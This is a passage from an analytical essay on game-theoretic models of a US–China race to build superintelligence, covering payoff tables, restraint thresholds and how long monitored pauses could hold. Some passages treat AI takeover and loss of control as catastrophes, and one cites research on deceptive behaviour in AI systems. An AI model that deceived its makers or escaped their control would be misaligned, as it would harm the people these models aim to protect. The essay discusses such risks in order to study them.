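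They defend the assumption by saying that advocates of racing want protection, not expansion or hegemony. Yet they also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as wanting "robust military superiority" that leads to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. Aschenbrenner wants America to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. These are gains from winning, even if the people who want them see them as defensive.

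A state that cares only about its security may also have a reason to build alone. If it holds back today, a future government in the rival country could still decide to build. The state would have much less to fear from that if it owned a controlled superintelligence. V can therefore be positive even if the state has no wish for conquest.

Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. That is true of the game, but they still have to show that states have this preference.

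Their other valuation, that domination is as bad as extinction, makes restraint harder to achieve. Not everyone shares it. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom they quote, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Suppose winning is worth nothing and domination is half as bad as extinction (V = 0, D = 5, L = 10). If the two projects fail independently, the joining threshold falls from 100% to 33%, and above 33% a state does best to restrain itself whatever its rival does.

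### An example and a misprint

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that puts survival first decides to build superintelligence. The United States is on the verge of building it and thinks doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States regards these outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk.

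This may look like a counterexample to their own thesis, but it fits an assurance game with too little trust. Count a disaster as −1 and everything else as 0, and suppose that the United States is far enough ahead to finish first if it builds. Its payoffs are:

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0 | −1 |
| US builds | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would too, because 0 is better than −0.1. It builds because it is only 80% sure that China will hold back, and it needs to be more than 90% sure. On these assumptions, a state holds back only if the chance that its rival will build is smaller than p, its own chance of losing control. If the United States put p at 30%, it would hold back even with the same doubts about China. Making the disaster ten times worse would not change its decision, because both choices risk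 the same disaster.

The general payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* does not match the text around it. As printed, it reads:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By the usual convention, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. If the other player cooperates, the row player gets 10 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the other defects, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant for both players, and neither has to trust the other. But in Katzke and Futerman's written description, a player whose partner defects does better to defect too. Swapping the entries "2, 0" and "0, 2" gives the game they describe, in which a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

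The slip does not damage the argument, but the corrected table favors cooperation much more than the example does. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability x gets 10x on average by cooperating and 2x + (1 − x) by defecting. Cooperating is better when x exceeds 1/9, so the player needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will cooperate, compared with 90% in the example.

Katzke and Futerman write that the more states prefer mutual restraint to mutual building, the less confident they need to be that a rival will hold back. More exactly, the confidence a state needs depends on how much it loses by building when its rival holds back (R − T), compared with how much it loses by holding back when its rival builds (P − S). These losses are 8 and 1 in the corrected table, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the example. So Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect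 fits the table better than the example.

### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game, but they start from the advocates' prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They write about AGI and warn readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact size.

| | Race alone (T) | Neither races (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
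|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They first lower the value of a race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely: a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that obey their individual users. Technical work on making AI do what its makers intend would address only the takeover. The lower value still leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma. Making a race worse cannot by itself produce an assurance game, and if the payoff fell below 0, the game would become chicken.

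Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. A state that races does just as well if its rival holds back and better if its rival races, so it would race if it had any doubt that its rival would hold back.

The last change, which raises R, the payoff for mutual restraint, from 3 to 5, is the one that produces the assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify it by the benefits of cooperation and the dangers that cooperation and deterrence would reduce. With these numbers, a state needs to be only 33% sure that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be its own better choice. But a state that cheated in secret could also enjoy some of the benefits, such as shared safety research, until it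 was caught. Those benefits raise T, the payoff for cheating, along with R, so only benefits that a state would lose by cheating reduce its temptation to cheat.

Their doubts about a decisive advantage matter whichever numbers one uses. An AI system might overwhelm rivals whose AI is far behind but not rivals who are only slightly behind, and long leads may be hard to keep because rivals can steal a better model or train their own on its output. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by powerful states. A rival about to lose might also turn to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think these points are conclusive, since AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. But they expect such rapid progress to make human control of the result less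 likely.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

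In the small model, a less decisive advantage reduces both V and D. Halving them for the fearful states lowers the solo threshold from 9.1% to 4.8% and the joining threshold from 29.4% to 13.5%, which makes restraint easier. This assumes that L, the harm from losing control, stays the same. If a system too weak to defeat an army is also less able to ruin its makers, L falls too, and if all three fall in proportion, the thresholds stay the same. Someone who doubts that the advantage would be decisive therefore needs a separate reason to think the danger is still large. The slower catastrophes on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list may be one, since they do not depend on a single system that can win a war.

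### A truce between close rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, offer another argument for cooperation. They think that the closer the rivals are to each other, the more reason they have to stop racing. They wrote after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that matched recent American ones, and many Americans took the release as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to agree to cancel the race.

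This shows that both runners prefer a truce to a race, as players do in a prisoner's dilemma. But if one agrees to the truce and stops, the other can collect $50 million at walking pace. Nothing in the story harms the winner, so each runner is still tempted to break the truce, and somebody has to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib suggest a laboratory run jointly by the two countries, transparent enough to reassure each that the other isn't hiding anything better. That would protect the balance of power, but the joint laboratory might lose control of what it built.

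They also make an exception for races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring a 5% gain, while AI that is 10% better might bring a 20% gain. The leader in such a race has good reason to keep racing. Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence in roughly this way.

Even without momentum, evenly matched rivals may not prefer a truce in which neither side builds. Ignoring loss of control, a fearful state with V = 1 and D = 4 would prefer racing to a truce only if it were more than 80% sure of winning. An ambitious state with V = 5 and D = 1 would need to be only about 17% sure. At even odds, only the fearful state would prefer the truce.

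In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) call AI competition a stag hunt, but for them the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict, and sharing the commercial gains. They point out that many people can use the same AI model without depriving one another, so one country's use need not come at another's expense. That is a reasonable argument about trade in chips and models, but it doesn't apply to military dominance, which only one of two rivals can have. And if a state could keep the benefits of trade while secretly building superintelligence, those benefits would raise T and R equally and leave the temptation to defect unchanged.

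### The racers' reply

Advocates of racing can accept most of the dangers and still argue that a state gains by winning if it is confident of keeping control. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's view that aligning superhuman AI, or getting it to act as intended, is difficult but probably doable. *The Selfish Moratorium* replies that the prisoner's dilemma argument assumes that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the expected benefit of supremacy. But the fearful states are in a prisoner's dilemma at p = 5% even though losing control would harm them ten times as much as winning would benefit them.

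Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would make control easier, for example by letting the leader pause for six months at a critical moment. This seriously weakens the case for an assurance game. Much of the evidence that a race is dangerous concerns haste, and a state whose rival has stopped has no need to hurry. Suppose each of the fearful states has a 20% chance of losing control in a race but only a 5% chance if it builds alone. Building alone is then worth 0.45, so each is tempted to break an agreement that the other keeps. The game is chicken if the two projects fail independently and a prisoner's dilemma if they share a single risk. Neither is an assurance game, no matter how much the states fear a race.

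Katzke and Futerman answer that a leader that took its time would give its rivals a chance to steal its work or attack it, so it could not count on both a decisive advantage and a slow, careful approach. If they are right, the lone builder would face a high chance of either losing control or war. Aschenbrenner hopes that security against theft and a large enough lead would avoid both. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, notes that his plan depends on AI remaining controllable and finds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for his optimism.

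Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational. But a rational state that valued victory and was confident that its engineers could control what they built would break the agreement. Before relying on a rival's restraint, a government would need to know how much the rival wants to win and how much it doubts its own ability to control what it builds.

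## Models that calculate when racing stops paying

Whether a state would keep an agreement depends on how it weighs victory against the danger of losing control, and several researchers have built models to calculate when the danger outweighs the benefit of winning. The best-known early model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, assumes that rival teams are racing to build a powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, competition in the model pushes the teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. But the model assumes that a team loses no more from a catastrophe than it gains from victory. Abraham and colleagues add that it leaves out players' incentives to invest in AI at all.

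In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms in a similar model. They find that when the market is above a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Other writers asked which game the rivals are playing, and by 2018 some were using estimates of AI's benefits and harms to choose between the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken and the stag hunt. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) agreed with Katzke and Futerman that the race is a trust dilemma. The two models with the most explicit switching points came later, from RAND and a group led by philosophers at KU Leuven.

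### What speed is worth

In the RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI whatever they choose. The model has four quantities:

- A: what the first country to develop AGI receives.
- B: what the other country receives.
- x: the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. This is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
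- c: what both countries lose if either accelerates.

The expected payoffs are:

- T (accelerate alone) = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R (both at baseline) = (A + B)/2
- P (both accelerate) = (A + B)/2 − c
- S (baseline alone) = xA + (1 − x)B − c

If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and the order of the payoffs makes it an assurance game.

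Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a slow country beats a fast one a quarter of the time. Speed is then worth 0.25 × 8, or 2.

| Outcome | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both at baseline (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline alone (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

Factors other than the danger can also change the game. If cutting corners added little speed, so that x was 0.45, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2 to 0.4, and even a loss of 1 would produce an assurance game. Raising the value of second place from 2 to 8 would similarly reduce the gain to 0.5.

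Tan also finds that sharing the prize makes states more willing to wait, even in a race already under way. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 1 unit to develop, and would do 10 units of damage to each state if it were unsafe. In Tan's model, the state that comes second must then receive 40% of the prize before its rival will wait until deployment benefits the two states combined. The required share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan suggests a treaty to redistribute the winnings, but Tan also assumes that the winner gains overwhelming dominance, which would make the treaty hard to enforce.

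### One shared cost

A larger catastrophe never gives a country a reason to hold back alone. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it gains 2 by accelerating too, whether c is 1, 3 or 1,000. A larger catastrophe also gives no reason to hold back alone in the version of the small model where two projects share a single risk.

The cost could instead rise when a second country accelerates. If it is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, the payoffs T, R, P and S become 7, 6, 2 and 3, and the game is chicken. If it is 3 when one accelerates and 6 when both do, the payoffs become 5, 6, 0 and 1, and restraint is the dominant strategy.

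Neither game can occur in the original model as long as c is positive and speed is an advantage. Under the RAND report's formulas, chicken requires a negative c, meaning that neglecting safety would benefit everyone. The report's appendix suggests that chicken could arise if the slower country were more likely to come first and second place were worth more than first. But 0.5 − x and A − B would then both be negative, so their product would still be positive and the country would still have reason to match an accelerating rival.

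*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a smaller model to isolate whether dangers add up. The model concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a still better one. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, some participants had described the decision to start such a process as a prisoner's dilemma, and others had objected. In Conitzer's model, each player gets a benefit of 1 from starting the process and no benefit if only the other player starts it. Each process does expected damage r to both players.

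If the damage adds up, each player gets 1 − 2r when both start. Conitzer works through three values of r. At 0.25, both players start and are glad they did. At 0.75, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.5, neither wants to start whatever the other does. If the second process adds no damage, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, and r = 1.5 produces a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two cases. The middle column below assumes that the second process adds half as much damage as the first.

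| Expected damage (r) | Damage adds up | Second adds half | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | Restraint dominant | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| 2.5 | Restraint dominant | Restraint dominant | Assurance game |

RAND's model also assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, but it contains a prisoner's dilemma because the countries compete for first place. If both accelerate, their efforts cancel out and leave only the downsides. In Conitzer's model, by contrast, each player benefits even if both go ahead, as two companies might if both used better AI to cure diseases. A wasteful race is therefore more likely when the prize depends on beating someone, even if the danger is the same.

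Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one tenant lights candles, it burns down whatever the other does, so the other may as well light some too. But it seems odd that both would light candles, since not lighting them is the natural starting point. Conitzer's best explanation is that the tenants have always lit small candles, which did no harm, so each still expects the other to light candles when the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect one another to keep going because they always have.

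### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses. Racing brings a fixed 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure the authors base loosely on expert surveys, while pausing removes the danger but costs speed. The other quantities are:

- The capability gap: how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard, starting from 0 at parity.
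- W, the winner's advantage: a safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C: what an uncontrolled superintelligence costs each state, which may be more than 1.
- Uncertainty: how loosely the outcome of the race follows from the gap.

Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so the uncertainty works more like luck in who wins.

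Write k for the risk of racing, 0.15, and b for k divided by the uncertainty. Let m be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too once C reaches

(W/k)(1 − e^(−b))m − 1.

A state whose rival races does best to pause once C reaches

((1 − k)W/k)(e^b − 1)m − 1.

With uncertainty at 0.1, b is 1.5. At parity, m is one half, so if the winner takes everything, the two thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.86, each state does best to pause even if its rival races.

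Once one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds. Roussel and colleagues sort the possible combinations into four "worlds":

- Preemption: both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- Trust: both racing and both pausing are stable.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

They say that Preemption is dominant near parity, where rivals are most tempted to cut corners. Their formulas can be used to test this claim, and the table does so with W held at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1.

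| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Only a mutual race is stable | Intermediate range | Only a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86: either | C above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31: either | C above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56: only the laggard races | C above 3.56 |

A race is inevitable over a wider range of C at a gap of 0.1 than at parity. The range is widest at a gap of about 0.13, where the frontrunner would win 79% of the time and the states race unless C exceeds 3.1. But at parity, a race remains possible for values of C up to 8.86. Parity is therefore the most dangerous position if the states distrust each other, but a moderate gap is more dangerous if they can trust each other to keep an agreement that suits them both.

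The reason is that the laggard gains more from racing while its rival pauses. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard has a 27% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if only it races. The frontrunner's chance would rise only from 73% to 92% if it alone raced. If C is 2, the frontrunner would keep an agreement to pause but the laggard would break it, so the frontrunner races too. Only the laggard has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors in this situation would need to watch the laggard most closely.

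Reducing the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7 at parity, the two thresholds drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers them even more, to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state gains less from speed when luck matters more.

### A pause that still has a winner

When both states observe the moratorium in this model, one of them still wins a safe superintelligence, and the loser's payoff depends on W. RAND's baseline pace also ends in AGI. Both models therefore compare a careful race with a reckless one, whereas a ban would aim to prevent the race.

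This difference can change which game the states are in. In the small model, fearful states value victory at 1, defeat at −4 and catastrophe at −10, so defeat is 5 worse than victory and catastrophe is 6 worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues count the first gap as 1 when the winner takes everything, which makes C 6/5, or 1.2. Because that is below 1.59, two evenly matched fearful states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the small model, the same states were in an assurance game when the chance of losing control was 15%.

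States that fear defeat have more reason to break an agreement to pause because the pause is worth less to them. It gives each state an even chance of winning or losing, worth −1.5 on average, whereas a ban that preserved the status quo would be worth 0. For these states, an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and safely could be harder to keep than an agreement not to develop it. This comparison assumes that the ban lasts. A government that expects the ban to collapse eventually into a contest should value it more like a pause.

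### Riskier means faster

Both models mostly vary how bad a catastrophe would be rather than its probability. RAND's c combines the two. Roussel and colleagues fix the probability, but their formulas also work with other values. The next table shows the results of changing it for two states at parity, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1.

| Risk of racing | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
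|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | C above 2.93 | C above 5.16 |
| 15% | 18% | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| 30% | 5% | C above 0.58 | C above 21.27 |

As the risk rises, states find it easier to pause together but harder to pause alone, because the safety level determines both the danger and how fast a state moves. A state that accepts a 30% risk skips twice as many precautions as one that accepts 15%, so it moves faster, and a rival that pauses has almost no chance of beating it.

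A government might instead learn that its usual methods are more dangerous than it thought. If the risk doubles to 30% while the speed advantage stays the same, the thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.29 and 3.06. New evidence that existing methods are more dangerous therefore favours restraint whatever the rival does, while a decision to take bigger risks for more speed can trap both states in a race. A model that uses one number for both risk and speed can't distinguish these two cases.

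In RAND's model, a state should never hold back alone, because the harm is already done once its rival accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a state that pauses alone might still win and prevent the catastrophe. At parity it would win 18% of the time, which cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A state will give up its even chance of winning for this small reduction only if C is very large.

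Both sets of authors assume that the two states agree about the danger, and both leave differing beliefs to later work.

### Playing more than once

In the models so far, each state chooses once, but real governments would watch each other and adjust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make it more like a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues test this in a second version of their model.

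The two countries now choose a pace in every round. After each round, with probability q, nobody has developed AGI yet and the race continues. If it continues, both countries receive an interim return on the AI they have built so far. If AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the single-round game and play stops.

Suppose that both countries adopt what game theorists call a grim trigger: each keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates in every later round. If interim returns are the same at either pace, the agreement holds when

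c > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that cheats benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and the chance of that is 1 − q. But because both countries will accelerate from then on, the cheating country loses c no matter when AGI arrives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where c is 1 and speed is worth 2, the agreement holds as long as the race has more than a 50% chance of continuing after each round.

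When q is 90%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. This assumes that each country chooses between the grim trigger and accelerating from the start, and it leaves out interim returns. Two countries that use the trigger get 6 each, and two that accelerate from the start get 5 each. If one accelerates while the other uses the trigger, the first gets 5.2 and the second gets 4.8. T, R, P and S are therefore 5.2, 6, 5 and 4.8, compared with 7, 6, 5 and 3 in a single round. A country now does better by cooperating if it is more than 20% sure that its rival will cooperate.

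The game ends when a country develops AGI, so a country that cheats and develops it in the same round escapes punishment. This is more likely the longer its rival takes to detect the cheating. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any given month, the agreement in the example survives if detection takes less than about six and a half months. With a 30% chance, detection must take less than two months. An agreement that held for years could therefore fail as AGI came within reach, and countries that foresaw this would have less reason to keep it in the meantime.

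RAND's model leaves out part of this problem because it keeps q the same in every round and at either pace. In practice, accelerating would presumably bring AGI sooner, as well as making the side that cheats more likely to get it first.

Returns earned during the race can strengthen or weaken cooperation. Abraham and colleagues emphasise that cooperation is stable in a long race if countries earn more per round when both show restraint than when both accelerate. But mutual acceleration could easily earn them more, since companies that develop AI faster can often sell better products. If q is 90%, the race lasts nine further rounds on average. The agreement in the example then breaks down if a country earns just 0.1 more in each round by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Expecting a long race makes retaliation effective, but it also means the extra profits have time to accumulate.

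### Watching and responding

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, so its players cannot observe a rival and respond. In their own model, each of two firms scales up a technology until it decides to stop for good. Each step raises the firm's future profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that expects its rival not to scale up further should continue as long as the proportional gain in profit is greater than the risk of disaster. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profits by 2%, the firm should continue if that month's risk of disaster is 1% but stop if it is 3%.

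If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the stopping point set by this rule, because each knows its rival will see it stop and stop too. But if firms take long enough to find out that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, even though that makes disaster certain. Each would gain too little by stopping, because its rival would keep racing for so long before finding out.

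In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, while a firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. An extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α, and an extra unit for its rival lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

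- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may race or may keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium, but racing at every stage is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the dividing lines are hazards of 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a firm that slows down to stay safe gives up less growth. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, the lines are 0.1 and 0.2.

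The prisoner's dilemma is not on this list. When the hazard is too low for restraint, both firms earn more from a race than from keeping pace, so the game is closer to deadlock. In the middle range, both prefer to keep pace and can do so, because each would see the other speed up and respond immediately. The paper also proves more generally that, for moderate hazards, the threat of racing forever can sustain a safe pace if and only if both firms prefer that pace to a race.

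Firms are again tempted to race when they can hide their work. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model where its rival can see it. In the middle range, firms can keep a safe pace only if the lag is short enough. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, taken from one of the paper's illustrations, a constant hazard of 0.6 allows a lag of about 0.09 units of time. A hazard of 0.9 allows 0.61, nearly seven times as long. Firms facing greater danger can tolerate slower detection because racing is worth less to them.

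These firms count disaster only as the end of their profits. A government that considers extinction much worse than earning nothing should be easier to restrain. But falling behind in the model only reduces a firm's profits, whereas a rival that gets ahead in superintelligence might be able to prevent any response.

### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep up a pause when each is tempted to advance in secret. Inspections can detect cheating, but they cost money, and catching it helps only if the other country still has time to respond. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

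In Gan's example, one country is six months behind. It makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so if the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn as it closes the gap. It would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, which shortens that time. The agreement requires the catch-up time to be at least 6.89 months. Even if both countries keep their word, it falls below that at month 18.9, and by month 24 it is only 5.74 months.

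Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If each country also commits to safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last until month 25.5. At the outset, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

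Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, but even the longest-lasting agreement in these examples would cover only a little more than half of that period. The countries could make an agreement last longer by limiting how many new chips they acquire, since it breaks down in these examples only because computing power keeps growing. Without such limits, inspections would have to become cheaper or responses faster as the pause went on.

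## When states hold different or hidden beliefs about control

The calculations so far assume that both states estimate the same chance of losing control and that each knows what the other thinks. If either assumption fails, two states that both fear catastrophe can still race, because each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's or because one misjudges the other's fears.

### Trusting oneself more than one's rival

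The fearful states of the small model still have V = 1, D = 4 and L = 10, but each now thinks its own project has a 5% chance of escaping control and its rival's has a 30% chance, with independent failures. The first column below shows the payoffs under these beliefs. In the second column, both states give every project a 17.5% chance of escaping control, the average of 5% and 30%.

| Outcome | Own project 5%, rival's 30% | Both projects 17.5% |
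|---|---|---|
| Build alone (T) | 0.45 | −0.93 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −4.35 | −4.21 |
| Restrain alone (S) | −5.80 | −5.05 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The states in the first column put the chance that a race would end in a loss of control at 33.5%, about the same as the 31.9% in the second. But each state in the first column would break an unpoliced ban, because it thinks the danger comes from the other's project and that it could build safely if the other held back.

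Write q for the risk a state sees in its own project and r for the risk it sees in its rival's. Building alone pays if q is below the solo threshold of 9.1%, whatever r is. If the rival is building, the gain from joining is

P − S = (1 − r) × [(1 − q)(V − D)/2 + D − qL].

Here r changes the size of the gain from joining the race but not its sign, so a state joins whenever q is below 29.4%, however reckless it thinks its rival is. Warning a government about its rival's carelessness therefore gives it no reason to stay out, but evidence that its own project is dangerous does.

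A rival's carelessness can be a reason to race. Suppose the winner can stop the loser from finishing, so only the winner's system matters. A state that joins then has an even chance of replacing its rival's system with its own. If it thinks the rival's project has a 5% chance of escaping, it joins as long as its own risk is below 48%. If it thinks the rival's risk is 30%, that threshold rises to 62%, so it could prefer to compete even if it thought its own project would probably end in disaster.

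If two states each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. Since they probably use similar methods, a joint technical study might bring their estimates closer. But estimates may also differ within each government. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders view uncertainty differently, and that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

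### When only one state is afraid

Now suppose the states disagree about how likely any superintelligence project is to escape control. State A thinks the chance is 40%, and state B thinks it is 5%. A's dominant strategy is restraint and B's is building, so B builds alone. B values this outcome at 0.45, while A values it at −6.40.

If A's estimate were 20% instead, A would still prefer that neither build, but it would build too once it knew B was building. Moderate fear on one side therefore leads to a race, and only strong fear makes that side hold back while the confident state builds. To prevent either outcome, A has to persuade, pay or threaten B.

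A would need to raise B's estimate of the danger above 9.1% to stop B from wanting to build alone, and above 29.4% to make B hold back whatever A does. But A would benefit from slowing B down even if the danger were small, so B has reason to discount A's warnings. B would find evidence harder to dismiss if its engineers could reproduce it on their own systems.

Payment looks promising because the two states disagree so much. B thinks it gives up only 0.45 by holding back, while A thinks it avoids a loss of 6.40. If they can measure these values on a common scale, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off by their own estimates. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, analyses a similar bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. That suits a confident state that is behind, but if B is ahead,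 A has less technology to offer and might have to offer trade or security guarantees instead. A would also need to pay in instalments, since B could take a single payment and then build. Such payments would also give a frightened government a reason to pretend to be confident.

A threat against B works if B expects the retaliation to lower its payoff by more than 0.45. But A cannot credibly threaten to build a superintelligence in reply, because by A's estimates, joining B would lower A's payoff from −6.40 to −6.94. A would have to threaten something else, such as sanctions or sabotage. It also has a reason to hide how frightened it is.

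A confident rival can also make a cautious state less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023) model states that give up safety for speed, at the risk of a disaster that affects everyone. They suggest that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds when its rival cuts corners on safety.

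### How sure a state has to be

When a state does not know its rival's beliefs, it has to judge how likely the rival is to hold back. The RAND model gives a simple rule for how likely is enough. Recall that a country which accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. Accelerating costs it c only if the rival would have stayed at the baseline pace, because otherwise both countries suffer the loss anyway. If y is the chance that the rival stays at the baseline, the expected cost of accelerating is yc. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

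y ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

In the earlier example, speed was worth 2. If c is 3, a country must be at least two thirds sure that its rival will show restraint. If c is 10, it needs to be only one fifth sure. If c is below 2, even certainty is not enough, and the country has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma.

In this formula, c is the country's own estimate of the loss, while its rival acts on a different estimate that the country cannot see. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival puts c below 2 and so will accelerate regardless. Then y cannot exceed 60%. A country that puts its own loss at 3 will accelerate too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint, while one that puts it at 10 can still hold back.

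Even 60% may be too optimistic. A rival that puts c above 2 wants mutual restraint but may still accelerate because of its own doubts.

### How a small doubt can spread

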